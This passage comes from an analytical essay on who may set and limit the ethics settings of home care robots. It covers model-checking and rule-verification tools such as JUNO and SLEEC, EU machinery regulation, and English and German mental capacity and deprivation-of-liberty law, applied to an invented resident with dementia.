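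The comparison works only for someone who could manage without the car. One paid carer in the focus groups thought Louis should be told that, unless he accepts the fall alerts, "we can't support you staying at home any more". An informal carer wanted people to sign a statement that they were accepting the robot instead of going into a care home, while one older participant had assumed that nobody would face that choice. If refusing means losing one's home, the provider can dictate most of the terms. Draper and Sorell accept that people who cannot agree to the terms may need alternatives, but do not say what these would be. Louis could choose much more freely if refusing the robot left the rest of his care unchanged.

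Liao and colleagues raise a related worry that a user who writes norms after seeing the manufacturer's and the legal system's could gain an unfair advantage. With a care robot, the provider probably has the advantage, because seeing a standard form first is of little use to a resident who can't change it.

Relatives can also apply pressure, even when they mean well. Louis depends on his daughters-in-law for food and clean clothes, so he may agree to their terms to keep the peace. Jenkins and Draper describe a dilemma for designers, because a customisable robot suits more residents than a fixed one but also allows a domineering carer to take over its controls. Draper and Sorell want to see potential users individually, which would help if the family is not in the room.

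It is unclear who should represent the family. Some participants thought that Louis's sons should make the decisions, although his daughters-in-law provided much of the care. Relatives may also disagree, and a robot that treats "the family" as one party would hide their disagreement.

The hardest problem is that a resident's cognition may decline after he signs the agreement. ACCOMPANY designed its robot for cognitively able people, and Bedaf and colleagues report that the older participants had to be free of cognitive decline. Suppose Louis signs an agreement at 75 and has dementia at 80. His veto on sharing health data with his family still stands, but he may no longer be able to reconsider it. He may ignore the robot because he has forgotten what it is for, which the agreement counts as a failure to cooperate and a reason to discuss removing the robot. The interview would then rely on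 him to understand the evidence and make a choice, which he may be unable to do.

Jenkins and Draper suggest revisiting decisions about data at intervals, but this helps only while Louis can take part. The 2018 version of Jiminy would not solve the problem either, because it treats stakeholders' values as fixed for the life of the system. An agreement could state which clauses continue after he loses the capacity to revise them, and which lapse. The law on surrogates determines whether anyone else may then change the remaining clauses.

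## Which limits no setting may cross, and how to check them

Louis and his family could agree on almost any setting for his robot, but most people in the focus groups would not have let him switch off the alarm after a serious fall. Nearly every proposal likewise fixes something that the settings cannot change. Poulsen and Burmeister have the designer fix the goals of each care task, Vanderelst and Willems's survey supports a ban on restraint, and Misselhorn's robot always obeys the resident's override. These limits protect different things, and the ban on restraint and the override protect the resident from help the robot might impose.

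### Why safety as a whole makes a bad limit

Suppose a maker sets a fixed safety limit by requiring every action to reach a minimum wellbeing score, whatever the value weight. In the earlier medication example, the wellbeing scores are 1 for reporting the missed dose, 0.2 for reminding the resident again and −1 for logging the dose. A minimum of 0 rules out logging, but the slider still determines whether the robot reports or reminds. Raising the minimum to 0.5 leaves only reporting, so the slider has no effect.

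A minimum for autonomy can cause the opposite problem. If no action may score below −0.5 for autonomy, the robot can't report. If the maker sets both minimums at these levels, the robot has no permitted action.

Most things a resident might want autonomy for carry some risk, including walking to the kitchen. If a limit ruled out all risk, the slider would have no effect in these cases, and the resident could choose little more than how polite the robot is.

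It is useful to separate the harm a robot does from the risks a resident takes. Limits on the robot's own motion and force, such as how fast an arm may move near someone's face, are easy to justify because being injured by the robot does not serve a resident's autonomy, and a visiting grandchild never agreed to the setting. Engineers can also measure speed and force. Residents can still adjust the robot within the limits, as Wang and colleagues' participants did when they asked for a firmer scratch.

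When a resident skips a painkiller, the harm comes from their illness, not the robot. They could have taken the same risk before the robot arrived, so a maker who forbids it takes away a freedom they already had.

The hard cases arise when the robot knows about a serious danger and could tell someone. A fixed duty to report is less intrusive than a duty to treat, since Louis could still send the ambulance crew away, but the proposals disagree about it. All four of Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robots report missed insulin, whereas the Andersons' adviser MedEthEx recommends accepting a fully autonomous refusal however serious the harm. The law on decision-making capacity also restricts what a robot's maker can decide here.

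### JUNO: checking a limit in every context

Once people agree on a limit, someone has to check that no setting breaks it. Model checking software explores every possible run of a system's model and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them, which is more thorough than testing a few settings.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, applied this method to HERA, the framework that judges an action by several ethical principles. They put HERA inside a software agent, JUNO, whose values change with the context. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and a list of changes to make to the HERA model while the condition holds. JUNO then repeats a cycle:

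1. It takes in facts from its surroundings and draws simple conclusions from them.
2. It returns to a default model and applies the changes for every context that holds.
3. It passes the result to HERA, which works out which actions are permissible.
4. It carries out one of those actions, or does nothing if there are none.

In one example, being able to see is worth 10 and using electricity subtracts 1, so turning on the lights in the evening has a net value of 9. In the night context, seeing is worth 0, so the lights stay off.

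Two contexts that can hold at once must not give different values to the same thing. Dennis and colleagues leave conflicting contexts to later work, but a care robot would soon encounter such a conflict. A resident might want reminders to matter less when visitors are present and more when insulin is due. Visitors often stay for lunch, when insulin may be due, so both contexts would apply.

The case study is a model of a smart home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The utilitarian version turns on the console whenever the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian version turns it on only when the parent wants to wrap presents. Either way, the system would be using the children to get some quiet, but the children benefit from the presents and not from the parent's television. Their enjoyment of the game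 doesn't count because it isn't one of the system's goals.

The researchers then proved the same safety property for both versions:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", B(fire) means that the agent believes there is a fire, ◇ means "eventually", and D(evacuate) means that the agent attempts an evacuation. So an agent that believes there is a fire will eventually try to evacuate the house, however the context changes.

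### Warning a resident about a new setting

When a property fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, a specific run that violates the property. Dennis and colleagues suggest showing counterexamples to users who change their settings, so that they don't have to learn by trial and error how the robot will behave in a fire. They did not test this suggestion with users.

Suppose safety in a fire scores 50, and Mrs Jones adds a context for visitors in which an interruption scores −60. She only wants the robot to stop talking over her friends. But if a fire starts during a visit, evacuating scores 50 − 60 = −10 and doing nothing scores 0, so a utilitarian agent does nothing. The model checker would find the sequence "visitors arrive, fire starts, no evacuation", and the software could warn her before saving the setting.

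It could also show her that any cost below 50 is safe. The fixed limit would then appear as a stop on the slider, which is much more helpful than blocking her from saving.

### What the proof leaves open

The fire property guarantees less than it seems to. If the smoke sensor is broken, the agent never believes there is a fire, so the property holds even if the house is burning. The word "eventually" also sets no deadline. An attempt to evacuate may also fail, for instance because the resident is asleep or can't manage the stairs.

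A limit that requires a robot to act needs a second limit that stops it from acting without cause. An agent that evacuated the house every evening would also satisfy the property. The Kantian version came close to this because its principle only rules actions out. On a quiet evening it was as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights, until the researchers let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions. A care robot that phoned the nurse every hour would likewise pass a test that checks only whether it reports missed insulin.

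The proof also cannot show that the chosen property is the right one. Dennis and colleagues ask whose ethics such a system captures and whom its developers left out when they consulted people. They also admit that the same techniques could encode unethical behaviour.

### The house that would not evacuate

A model needs checking even if the people concerned have read and approved it. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue this from their own mistake in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They had given JUNO the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. In their model, having the lights on scored −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scored 10.

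When a fire broke out after dark, the house did not evacuate the people inside. They needed the lights on to see their way out, but having the lights on counted as slightly bad. Because this made a bad thing the means to their safety, the principle forbade it, even though safety was worth 10 points.

Two specialists in machine ethics missed the problem even though the model looked simple, and their earlier team could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the waste becomes a side effect, which the principle can permit. A care home manager who approved the original model would have been unlikely to notice that its verdict on a fire depended on where someone had entered the value "−1".

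Dennis and Fisher distinguish between checking that software applies its ethical rules correctly and checking that the rules are the right ones. In earlier work, Fisher, Dennis and others had a robot keep a person away from danger while following Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They proved that the robot broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only when every alternative broke a higher law. This proof checked that the robot applied the laws correctly, but did not check whether the laws suit anyone's needs. Dennis and Fisher test the rules themselves with scenarios that have an agreed answer, such as a fire at any time of day.

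They suggest a robot that learns its user's values could rerun such scenarios after each change and flag any preference that conflicts with standard ethics. This would suit a moral avatar. But "standard ethics" would have to mean a short list of fixed limits, or the robot would flag every resident with unusual values.

### Writing limits as rules

HERA's limits depend on scores and causal chains that few residents could read. SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are closer to ordinary language. Beverley Townsend and others published a method for deriving them in 2022. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) builds that method into a longer process.

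Developers first list what the robot can sense and do. They then work with ethicists, lawyers, users and others to choose the relevant principles and find a practical stand-in for each. For example, asking for a person's agreement can stand in for respecting their autonomy, and the robot can do this with speech recognition. The group then writes rules for what the robot must do when a given event occurs, how quickly, and with what exceptions.

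Calinescu and colleagues use the example of ALMI, a prototype based on the same model of robot that Landuyt steered through hospital corridors. It helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules are:

| When this happens | The robot must | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
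| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not agree, do not call for 4 minutes |

Each rule looks sensible, but a toolkit called SLEEC-TK, which compares rules in pairs, finds a conflict between the last two. Suppose someone falls and tells the robot not to call, and the smoke alarm sounds half a minute later. The robot must call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but it may not call for four. (The paper's text gives the ban as three minutes, which causes the same problem.)

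One solution in the paper is to cut the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This removes the conflict, since at least one of the two minutes allowed after a smoke alarm is always left for the call. But it also means that the robot respects the refusal of the person on the floor for only one minute, even when there is no smoke. After that minute the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the decision is left to some other part of the software.

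The developers could instead have kept the four-minute ban and made an exception for the smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe the running robot, so the shorter ban seems unnecessary. Software can find the conflict, but choosing between these fixes requires deciding how much a refusal should count.

Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules together. Its users also list what the robot must never do and what it must always be able to do, so the tool can find rules that are too weak or too strict. It flags the fall rule as too strict because an unconscious person can't agree to a call for help. The robot would therefore never call for the people who need help most. The revised rule bans calling without agreement only if the person is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask whether they are all right and recognise a reply.

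The revised rule still doesn't handle the case of someone with a broken hip who says "I'm fine." It treats the answer as a refusal, although the person may be confused. This could easily happen because ALMI's intended users have mild cognitive impairment. Agreement is only a proxy for autonomy, and no tool that compares the rules with each other can detect when the proxy is wrong.

Developers must also check that the robot's design obeys the rules. In the paper's example, engineers program the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool returns a sequence of events in which someone falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the pasta and two more to make the call, one minute longer than the rule allows.

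SLEEC rules can serve as fixed limits on an ethics setting because they do not set the robot's goals. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes them as rules for how a system responds to particular conditions, with exceptions that change a principle's weight depending on context. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives them a precise logical form that standard reasoning software can process, but calls for an ethical review of the whole system as well.

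Changing the rules after delivery is harder. In Calinescu and colleagues' design, the rules act as guardrails outside the robot's main program, so developers can update them without retraining the whole robot. But an adjustable care robot would need to adapt to a new user's preferences while keeping the guarantees that earlier checks established, and the researchers list this problem as unsolved.

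### What European law fixes

From 20 January 2027, the main binding EU rules on a mobile care robot's settings will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines with powered moving parts but excludes household appliances and information technology equipment that fall under certain other EU laws, so a talking tabletop robot may be outside it. It also excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

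Under the most relevant clause, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. "Operator" includes anyone who adjusts the machine, so a daughter who does so through a phone app probably counts. The manufacturer must also plan for misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour, such as a worried relative turning a slider all the way up.

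Several other requirements affect adjustable robots:

- A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- An emergency stop, where the regulation requires one, must work in every operating mode.
- Protection against dangerous contact, and against psychological stress from interacting with the machine, must suit the way people and the machine share a space.
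- Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way that operators can understand.

None of this specifies how a maker should balance autonomy against wellbeing. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and its requirements apply where the machine presents that hazard. A fast-moving arm is clearly a hazard, but an untaken painkiller probably isn't, because the robot isn't the source of the harm. A fall alarm is a less clear case, especially if the maker sells the robot as protection against lying undiscovered on the floor after a fall.

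Adjusting an ethics slider that the manufacturer supplies is unlikely to count as a "substantial modification" under the regulation, because that term covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The manufacturer therefore has to consider the slider's whole range before selling the robot.

The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. In July 2026 the European Union changed how and when these apply through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The current dates are:

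| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the deadline for the equivalent machinery requirements |

The December 2027 date could matter for Misselhorn's suggestion that software might one day read residents' emotional responses to moral scenarios. For machinery, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

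It is unclear whether an ethical reasoner would count as high-risk. The new definition of a safety component includes anything intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, which seems to cover software that decides when to report missed insulin. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation's strictest category of assessment includes machines that use machine learning for safety functions and whose behaviour can evolve. A value profile that keeps learning might put a robot in that category, while a hand-written HERA model probably would not. Hand-written models can still fail badly, as Dennis and Fisher's house shows.

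Many makers will also consult ISO 13482, the international safety standard for this kind of robot, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In June 2026 ISO listed a second edition, covering service robots in both personal and professional use, as a final draft that would replace the 2014 version. The new edition may be out by now, since the testing company Intertek refers to an updated "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The draft covers physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety functions, but not medical or industrial robots. Like the Machinery Regulation, it is much more useful for setting limits on the force a robot may apply than for deciding when it should call a nurse.

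### Protecting the control itself

All these checks assume that whoever changes a setting has the right to do so. The simplest safeguard is to give people separate permissions to see a setting, suggest a change and approve one. ElliQ already does this for goals that relatives suggest. If a machine's operating modes need different protective measures, the European Union requires a selector that locks in each position, or another way to restrict some functions to certain categories of operator. A care robot could similarly protect its ethics setting with a personal code for each user.

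If Louis and his family must both approve every change, the current setting stays whenever they disagree, which favors whoever chose the first setting. A better rule might let a resident who can decide for himself reduce monitoring without his family's approval, down to the fixed limit, and require his approval for any increase.

The emergency stop needs to be separate from these permissions, because anyone near a moving arm should be able to stop it. It should also be separate from the alerts, so that if a resident stops the robot because it is blocking the hallway, it can still send an alert when someone falls.

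A log should record who changed a setting, when, and what the robot will now do differently. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or its configuration. It also requires a record of interventions and safety software versions for five years. For software-based safety systems in machines whose behaviour evolves, it requires one year of data on safety-related decisions. The five-year and one-year records exist only so that manufacturers can show the authorities that they comply. A resident who wants to know who turned up the alerts needs a separate plain-language log that they can open themselves.

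If Louis enters his code while his daughter-in-law stands over him, the log shows only that Louis made the change. A series of changes that all happened during her visits would be stronger evidence that she pressured him. The log can also invade his privacy. If he pauses the monitoring every Friday evening, relatives who read the log will see the pattern, which he may not want them to know about, so he should decide which of them can read it.

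Some settings also need a time limit. If a resident pauses monitoring for a private conversation, the pause should end automatically, as Draper and Sorell suggest. Long-term preferences should not expire this way, because the robot would need another setting to replace them. If it returned to a cautious factory default, a resident who forgot to renew a preference would lose control without having decided to. It would be safer to keep the preference and prompt a review, for instance after a hospital stay or a new prescription.

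A software update should prompt a review too, because it can change what a setting does without changing the number on the screen. With the slider at 0.60, a robot that used to give another reminder might now call the nurse. The maker can repeat the checks after every update and show the resident each situation in which the robot would now behave differently.

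## Who has the authority to choose for a person with dementia

Most proposals for adjustable care robots assume that the resident can make decisions. The proposals by Misselhorn and by Sorell and Draper both leave out people with dementia, who have a lot to gain from a robot that helps them stay at home. The law covers decisions made for people who can't make their own, but it was written with carers and locked doors in mind, not robots.

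An invented case shows how the law applies. Irene is 82, has moderate dementia and lives alone in her own flat. A home-care agency has supplied a mobile robot that can talk, send alerts, operate an electric lock on the front door and stand in the doorway. About three nights a week, Irene puts on her coat and goes out at two in the morning. She is usually back within half an hour, but twice the police have found her a mile away and driven her home. Her son Mark wants the robot set to stop her from leaving.

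### One decision at a time

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that every adult has the capacity to make decisions. Someone lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. An unwise choice does not prove that they lack capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help them decide before treating them as unable to do so.

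Irene may therefore have capacity for some of the robot's settings and not for others:

| Setting | What Irene has to understand and weigh |
|---|---|
| The robot plays a chime or speaks when she goes to the door | Which sound she would rather hear |
| The robot alerts Mark when she goes out | That Mark will know, and may ring her or drive over |
| The robot may block the door | That she goes out at night and has got lost, and how it would feel to find the robot in the way |

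She might manage the first easily and the second on a good morning, but she might never manage the third, because she doesn't remember the police bringing her home.

A single slider from autonomy to safety would settle all three decisions at once, so Irene could move it only if she had the capacity to make the hardest one. If the maker splits the slider into separate questions, she keeps control of the chime and perhaps of the alert. A demonstration can also help her decide, because it is much easier to grasp than a description. The robot could stand in the doorway at eleven in the morning while someone she trusts asks what she thinks of it.

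The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects this kind of test. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), it objects that assessors apply the test to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume to measure the inner workings of the human mind. A person who fails loses the right to have their decision recognised in law. The first objection has some force, since nobody tests Mark's capacity before he goes for a walk at night. But the committee wants supporters to work out what Irene wants, which also involves judging what is in her mind.

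### Who could choose

Irene herself, with support, is the obvious candidate. Only she knows what it is like to want to be outside at two in the morning, and with help she may be able to decide. The committee's examples of support include a trusted person, help with communication, and planning ahead. But a supporter can steer her answer. The committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence, but Mark could influence Irene with hardly any of these, just by asking, "You don't want to get lost again, do you?"

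Irene may have appointed an attorney for health and welfare while she still had capacity. The best argument for letting this person decide is that she chose them. A valid decision by an attorney also takes priority over the judgement of ordinary carers. However, Irene probably had hospitals and care homes in mind, and may have signed the document long before anyone considered using a robot to guard her door. Nobody routinely checks an attorney's everyday decisions. If she appointed no one, the Court of Protection, which handles these cases in England and Wales, can appoint a deputy. Under the Act, the court should prefer making a single order to appointing a deputy, and should keep any deputy's powers as narrow and brief as practicable.

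Being Irene's son gives Mark no legal power to decide for her in England and Wales, although relatives often assume that next of kin have it. The mental health charity Mind's guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describes a legal right to take certain steps in a person's care. More exactly, the Act protects Mark, like any carer, from liability if he reasonably believes that Irene lacks capacity for the decision and that he is acting in her best interests. He knows her habits better than any professional, but he also gets the phone call at three in the morning, so he has his own reason to want the door shut. Attorneys and deputies must have regard to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* and be able to explain how they did so, a duty that relatives without an appointment don't have.

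The clinical team can find out why Irene walks. Pain, an infection or a new medicine can disturb someone's sleep, and treating the cause may make the setting unnecessary. Clinicians also have more practice than Mark in assessing capacity. But they mostly see Irene by day, and they cannot know from their training how much danger she would accept in order to walk.

The agency knows how quickly somebody can reach the flat at night, but it also wants to avoid blame and save staff time. English law already limits what a provider can approve for itself. A care home whose arrangements deprive a resident of liberty must apply to the local council for authorisation. It can grant itself a short urgent authorisation while it waits.

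A court is the most independent candidate, since it has no staff rota to fill and can hear both Irene's side and Mark's. It is also expensive and slow, and Irene's walking could start, change and stop in less time than a case can take. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026), by Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, a project whose volunteers observe hearings, describes a case about the care of a young woman known as BW. The case has been running since December 2022, at what the judge called considerable public expense, and the court will review it again in April 2027.

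### Best interests in England and Wales

Whoever decides for Irene under the Mental Capacity Act must act in her best interests. The Act does not define the term, but it does say how to go about the decision. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the decision-maker has to:

- avoid assumptions based only on her age, appearance, condition or behaviour
- consider whether she might regain capacity, in case the decision can wait
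- involve her as far as possible
- consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and her values, including anything she wrote while she had capacity
- consult the people who care for her, where this is practicable and appropriate

The notes stress that the test is objective and does not consist in working out what the person would have wanted. All the relevant circumstances count, and none has automatic priority. If Irene wrote a careful statement ten years ago that nobody should ever lock her in, it would carry great weight but would not by itself decide the outcome.

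The notes date from the same time as the Act, and judges have since given more weight to the person's own view. In 2013, in *Aintree v James*, the Supreme Court held that the purpose of the best interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. A court can still decide against what Irene wants after listening to her carefully. The Act's main protection against excessive caution is the duty to consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose, so Mark can't choose the lock if a voice prompt at the door would be enough.

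Mr Justice Munby made the best-known judicial remark on excessive caution in *Local Authority X v MM* (2007), when he asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" He was deciding how far a council could control the life of a woman with schizophrenia and a learning disability, including her contact with her long-term partner.

Mark's risk assessment will probably list the ways Irene could come to harm outside but none of the harms that could happen indoors, so the lock will look harmless. Suppose that letting her walk would lead to one serious injury in five years. At three nights a week, the robot would have to turn her back about 780 times to prevent it. If she shrugs and goes back to bed, that may be justified. If she weeps and hammers on the door, the robot is causing 780 bad nights, and Irene, who is 82, might also panic and hurt herself in the hallway.

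Munby accepted in the same passage that it will often be right to put physical safety first. Happiness depends on safety too, since a car could kill Irene and a broken hip usually makes a person miserable. But his argument rules out treating safety as the only thing at stake. A robot's software could easily make this mistake, because it can count how often she goes out and for how long, but has no good way to measure misery.

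### Will and preferences

Under Article 12 of the United Nations disability convention, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to use it. Any measure that affects this capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences. It must also be proportionate and free of conflicts of interest, last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular independent review.

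The committee interprets Article 12 more strictly than the text itself. It holds that a lack of mental capacity can never justify taking a decision away from someone, that support must never turn into deciding for them, and that the principle of best interests does not comply with the article for adults. If a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, it says, others must act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences. The committee also insists on a person's right to take risks and make mistakes.

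The United Kingdom ratified the convention in 2009, but Parliament has not made it part of domestic law, and the committee's comments do not bind courts. Many states that have ratified it still have guardians, but the committee has continued to tell governments to abolish guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making, according to a collection of its recommendations by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

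This standard prevents a common abuse, in which the people around Irene question her capacity only when she makes an unsafe choice. It is less helpful when she wants two incompatible things. At two in the morning she wants to go out, but by day she says that she wants to stay in her flat and is frightened of getting lost. The committee does not explain which of these is her will. Its standard also does not mean opening the door whenever she asks, because support must protect her rights, including the right to life and physical integrity.

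Germany has moved towards this standard without abolishing guardians. Under section 1821 of its Civil Code, in its present form since January 2023, a court-appointed guardian (*Betreuer*) must find out the person's wishes and follow them. One exception applies if following them would put the person or their property in considerable danger and illness or disability prevents the person from recognising the danger or acting on that insight. A guardian who can't establish any wishes must follow the person's presumed will instead.

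An English decision-maker treats Irene's wish to go out as one factor among others. A German guardian has to follow it unless the danger is considerable and her dementia keeps her from recognising it, so the guardian would have to justify refusing. Going out on a quiet street on a mild night probably doesn't meet that condition, but going out beside a main road on a frosty night may. The exception leaves a lot to the guardian's judgement of danger, and the committee would say that it reintroduces best interests under another name. That seems too harsh, because a guardian can't use the exception just because they think Irene would be better off in bed.

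### A setting decides hundreds of nights at once

All these rules fit a robot's settings badly. A person's capacity and best interests depend on the decision and the moment, but Mark would choose the setting once and the robot would apply it about 156 times a year. On some of those nights, Irene may know exactly where she is and what she is doing. The robot would still stop her, whereas a carer who saw this could not reasonably believe that she lacked capacity, and so would have no protection under the Act for stopping her.

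Like the robot's setting, a care plan under which night staff encourage Irene back to bed covers hundreds of nights, and nobody thinks that unlawful. But a night worker who notices that she is calm and properly dressed can depart from the plan and walk to the corner with her, whereas the robot will depart from its setting only if somebody foresaw the occasion.

According to the explanatory notes, consultation may not be appropriate for every small daily decision, such as whether to watch television, but it becomes necessary when a series of minor decisions adds up to a significant one. A robot's setting is such a series. Mark may be entitled to talk his mother out of one walk on his own judgement, but he shouldn't make the same choice for every night of the year without consulting anyone.

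In German hospitals, care homes and other institutions, a guardian or attorney needs a court's approval to deprive someone of liberty for a long period or regularly, whether by mechanical devices, medicines or any other means (Civil Code, section 1831). A robot that bars a care home resident's door every night would seem to fall under this rule, although lawmakers had bed rails and straps in mind. The rule is less clear for someone living in her own home.

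A setting should cover as few situations as possible. "Hold the door if it is below freezing and she has no coat, and call someone at once" is much easier to justify than "keep her in at night", because the people deciding can picture the occasion. A setting should also have a review date. Loosening a setting should be easier than tightening it, as is already the case for formal authorisations in England, where carers can reduce restrictions under an existing authorisation without a review or a new authorisation, according to the health department's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026).

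### When stopping someone becomes a deprivation of liberty

English law distinguishes restraint from deprivation of liberty. *Deprivation of liberty* (Ruck Keene, 2026), a set of slides by a barrister who specialises in mental capacity, gives the Act's two forms of restraint: using or threatening force to make someone do a thing they resist, and restricting their freedom of movement, whether or not they resist. Whoever sets the robot to stand in Irene's doorway therefore restrains her even on the nights when she doesn't mind, but having a voice tell her it is two in the morning does not restrain her.

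If Irene cannot consent, restraint is lawful only if it is in her best interests and is necessary and proportionate to the risk of harm to her. Danger to other people falls under different law, and Mark's broken sleep is not a legal reason to restrain her. Ruck Keene adds that restraint should not be used just because it is lawful.

A deprivation of liberty is more serious. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal procedure for it, and the person must be able to challenge it in court. From 2014, English courts followed the test in *Cheshire West*. Under that test, people who lacked capacity to agree to their living arrangements were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave, even if they were happy. A robot that watched Irene all day and barred her door at night would very probably have met the test.

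On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in a case brought by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland, which lawyers call *AGNI*. The court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) describes a test with many factors, none of them decisive, including the type of restriction, its duration, its purpose, its effect on the person and how carers apply it. In borderline cases, judges can compare the arrangement with confinement in a prison cell.

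The court also distinguished consent from capacity. Irene may be unable to make a legally valid decision about her care but still be able to consent for the purposes of Article 5. She needs only a basic awareness of how she lives and the ability to show whether she is happy with it. If her attitude is in serious doubt, nobody may infer that she consents.

The barristers Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) summarise the judgment in detail in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*. In the case of a woman who walks at night, parts of the judgment support each side, and the following parts help Mark. The judges described locking a care home's doors, to stop people who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street, as a fairly limited restriction. They also thought a deprivation of liberty less likely when someone lives in their own home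 in accordance with their wishes. Restrictions there would have to be more severe to count as one, for example a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion.

But the judges also held that if a person shows that they do not accept being confined, this will usually mean a deprivation of liberty, and the health department's guidance lists attempts to leave as a form of objection. When Irene goes to the door, she could be wandering or objecting, and the best evidence is probably how she reacts when the robot turns her away from the door. The same setting looks like a limited restriction if she accepts a cup of tea, but like coercion if she pushes the robot and shouts.

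The robot's log could mislead people about whether Irene objects. After twenty nights of finding the robot in her way, she may stop trying the door. The log would then show no objections, and a reviewer might conclude that she was content when she had given up. The guidance warns that compliance is not always consent, and that people may hide their feelings because they feel under pressure or don't want to be a burden. A reviewer should therefore look at the first weeks of the log as well as the last, and should meet Irene. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) discusses a care home case in which a very experienced assessor decided that a resident was not deprived of her liberty, although the assessor had been unable to engage with her. The council's own social worker thought that the assessor had missed part of the picture, and the council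 took a neutral position in court.

Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that the three disability charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The old test was valuable because somebody independent regularly checked the arrangements of people who would never complain, but it also meant intrusive assessments for many people who were happy where they lived. The Supreme Court did not think the wish for regular reviews justified stretching the meaning of deprivation of liberty. That may be the right reading of Article 5, but it leaves fewer people to notice when a robot's setting has been badly chosen.

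### How settled the law is in late 2026

Lower courts have been applying the new test since June, mostly in rulings that depend on their own facts and do not bind other courts, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026). The judge in the care home case saw the rulings up to September as a spectrum, from people who were happy with their placement to people who strongly objected. In one borderline case, the person's objections were only occasional and changeable, as they are for many people with dementia.

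Two cases from October suggest that having one's own front door does not settle whether a person is deprived of liberty. BW is autistic, rents her own flat, holds the key and can keep staff out. She can go out with staff, or alone under an agreement about where she may go. Her council argued that this was far from a prison cell. The judge replied that BW was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed, and that hers was not a marginal case. The other case is closer to Irene's. In *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026), the person's objection to having to be in by early evening counted in favour of a deprivation of liberty.

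The law may change again, because one of the first detailed rulings under the new test was on its way to the Court of Appeal at the end of October (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026). The first detailed ruling about hospital treatment came only in late November (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI*, 2026).

In 2019, Parliament passed the Liberty Protection Safeguards to replace the procedure. Governments kept postponing them, and in October 2025 ministers announced another consultation for the first half of 2026, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The new safeguards were still not in force in August 2026.

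For now, the procedure depends on where the person lives. In a hospital or care home, the council authorises a deprivation of liberty through the older Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. In someone's own home, only the Court of Protection can authorise it. An attorney or deputy can't authorise it in either place. Kelly and colleagues noticed a passage in the judgment that may allow a substitute to consent for someone who can't express any view. This wouldn't help Mark, because Irene expresses her view by putting on her coat.

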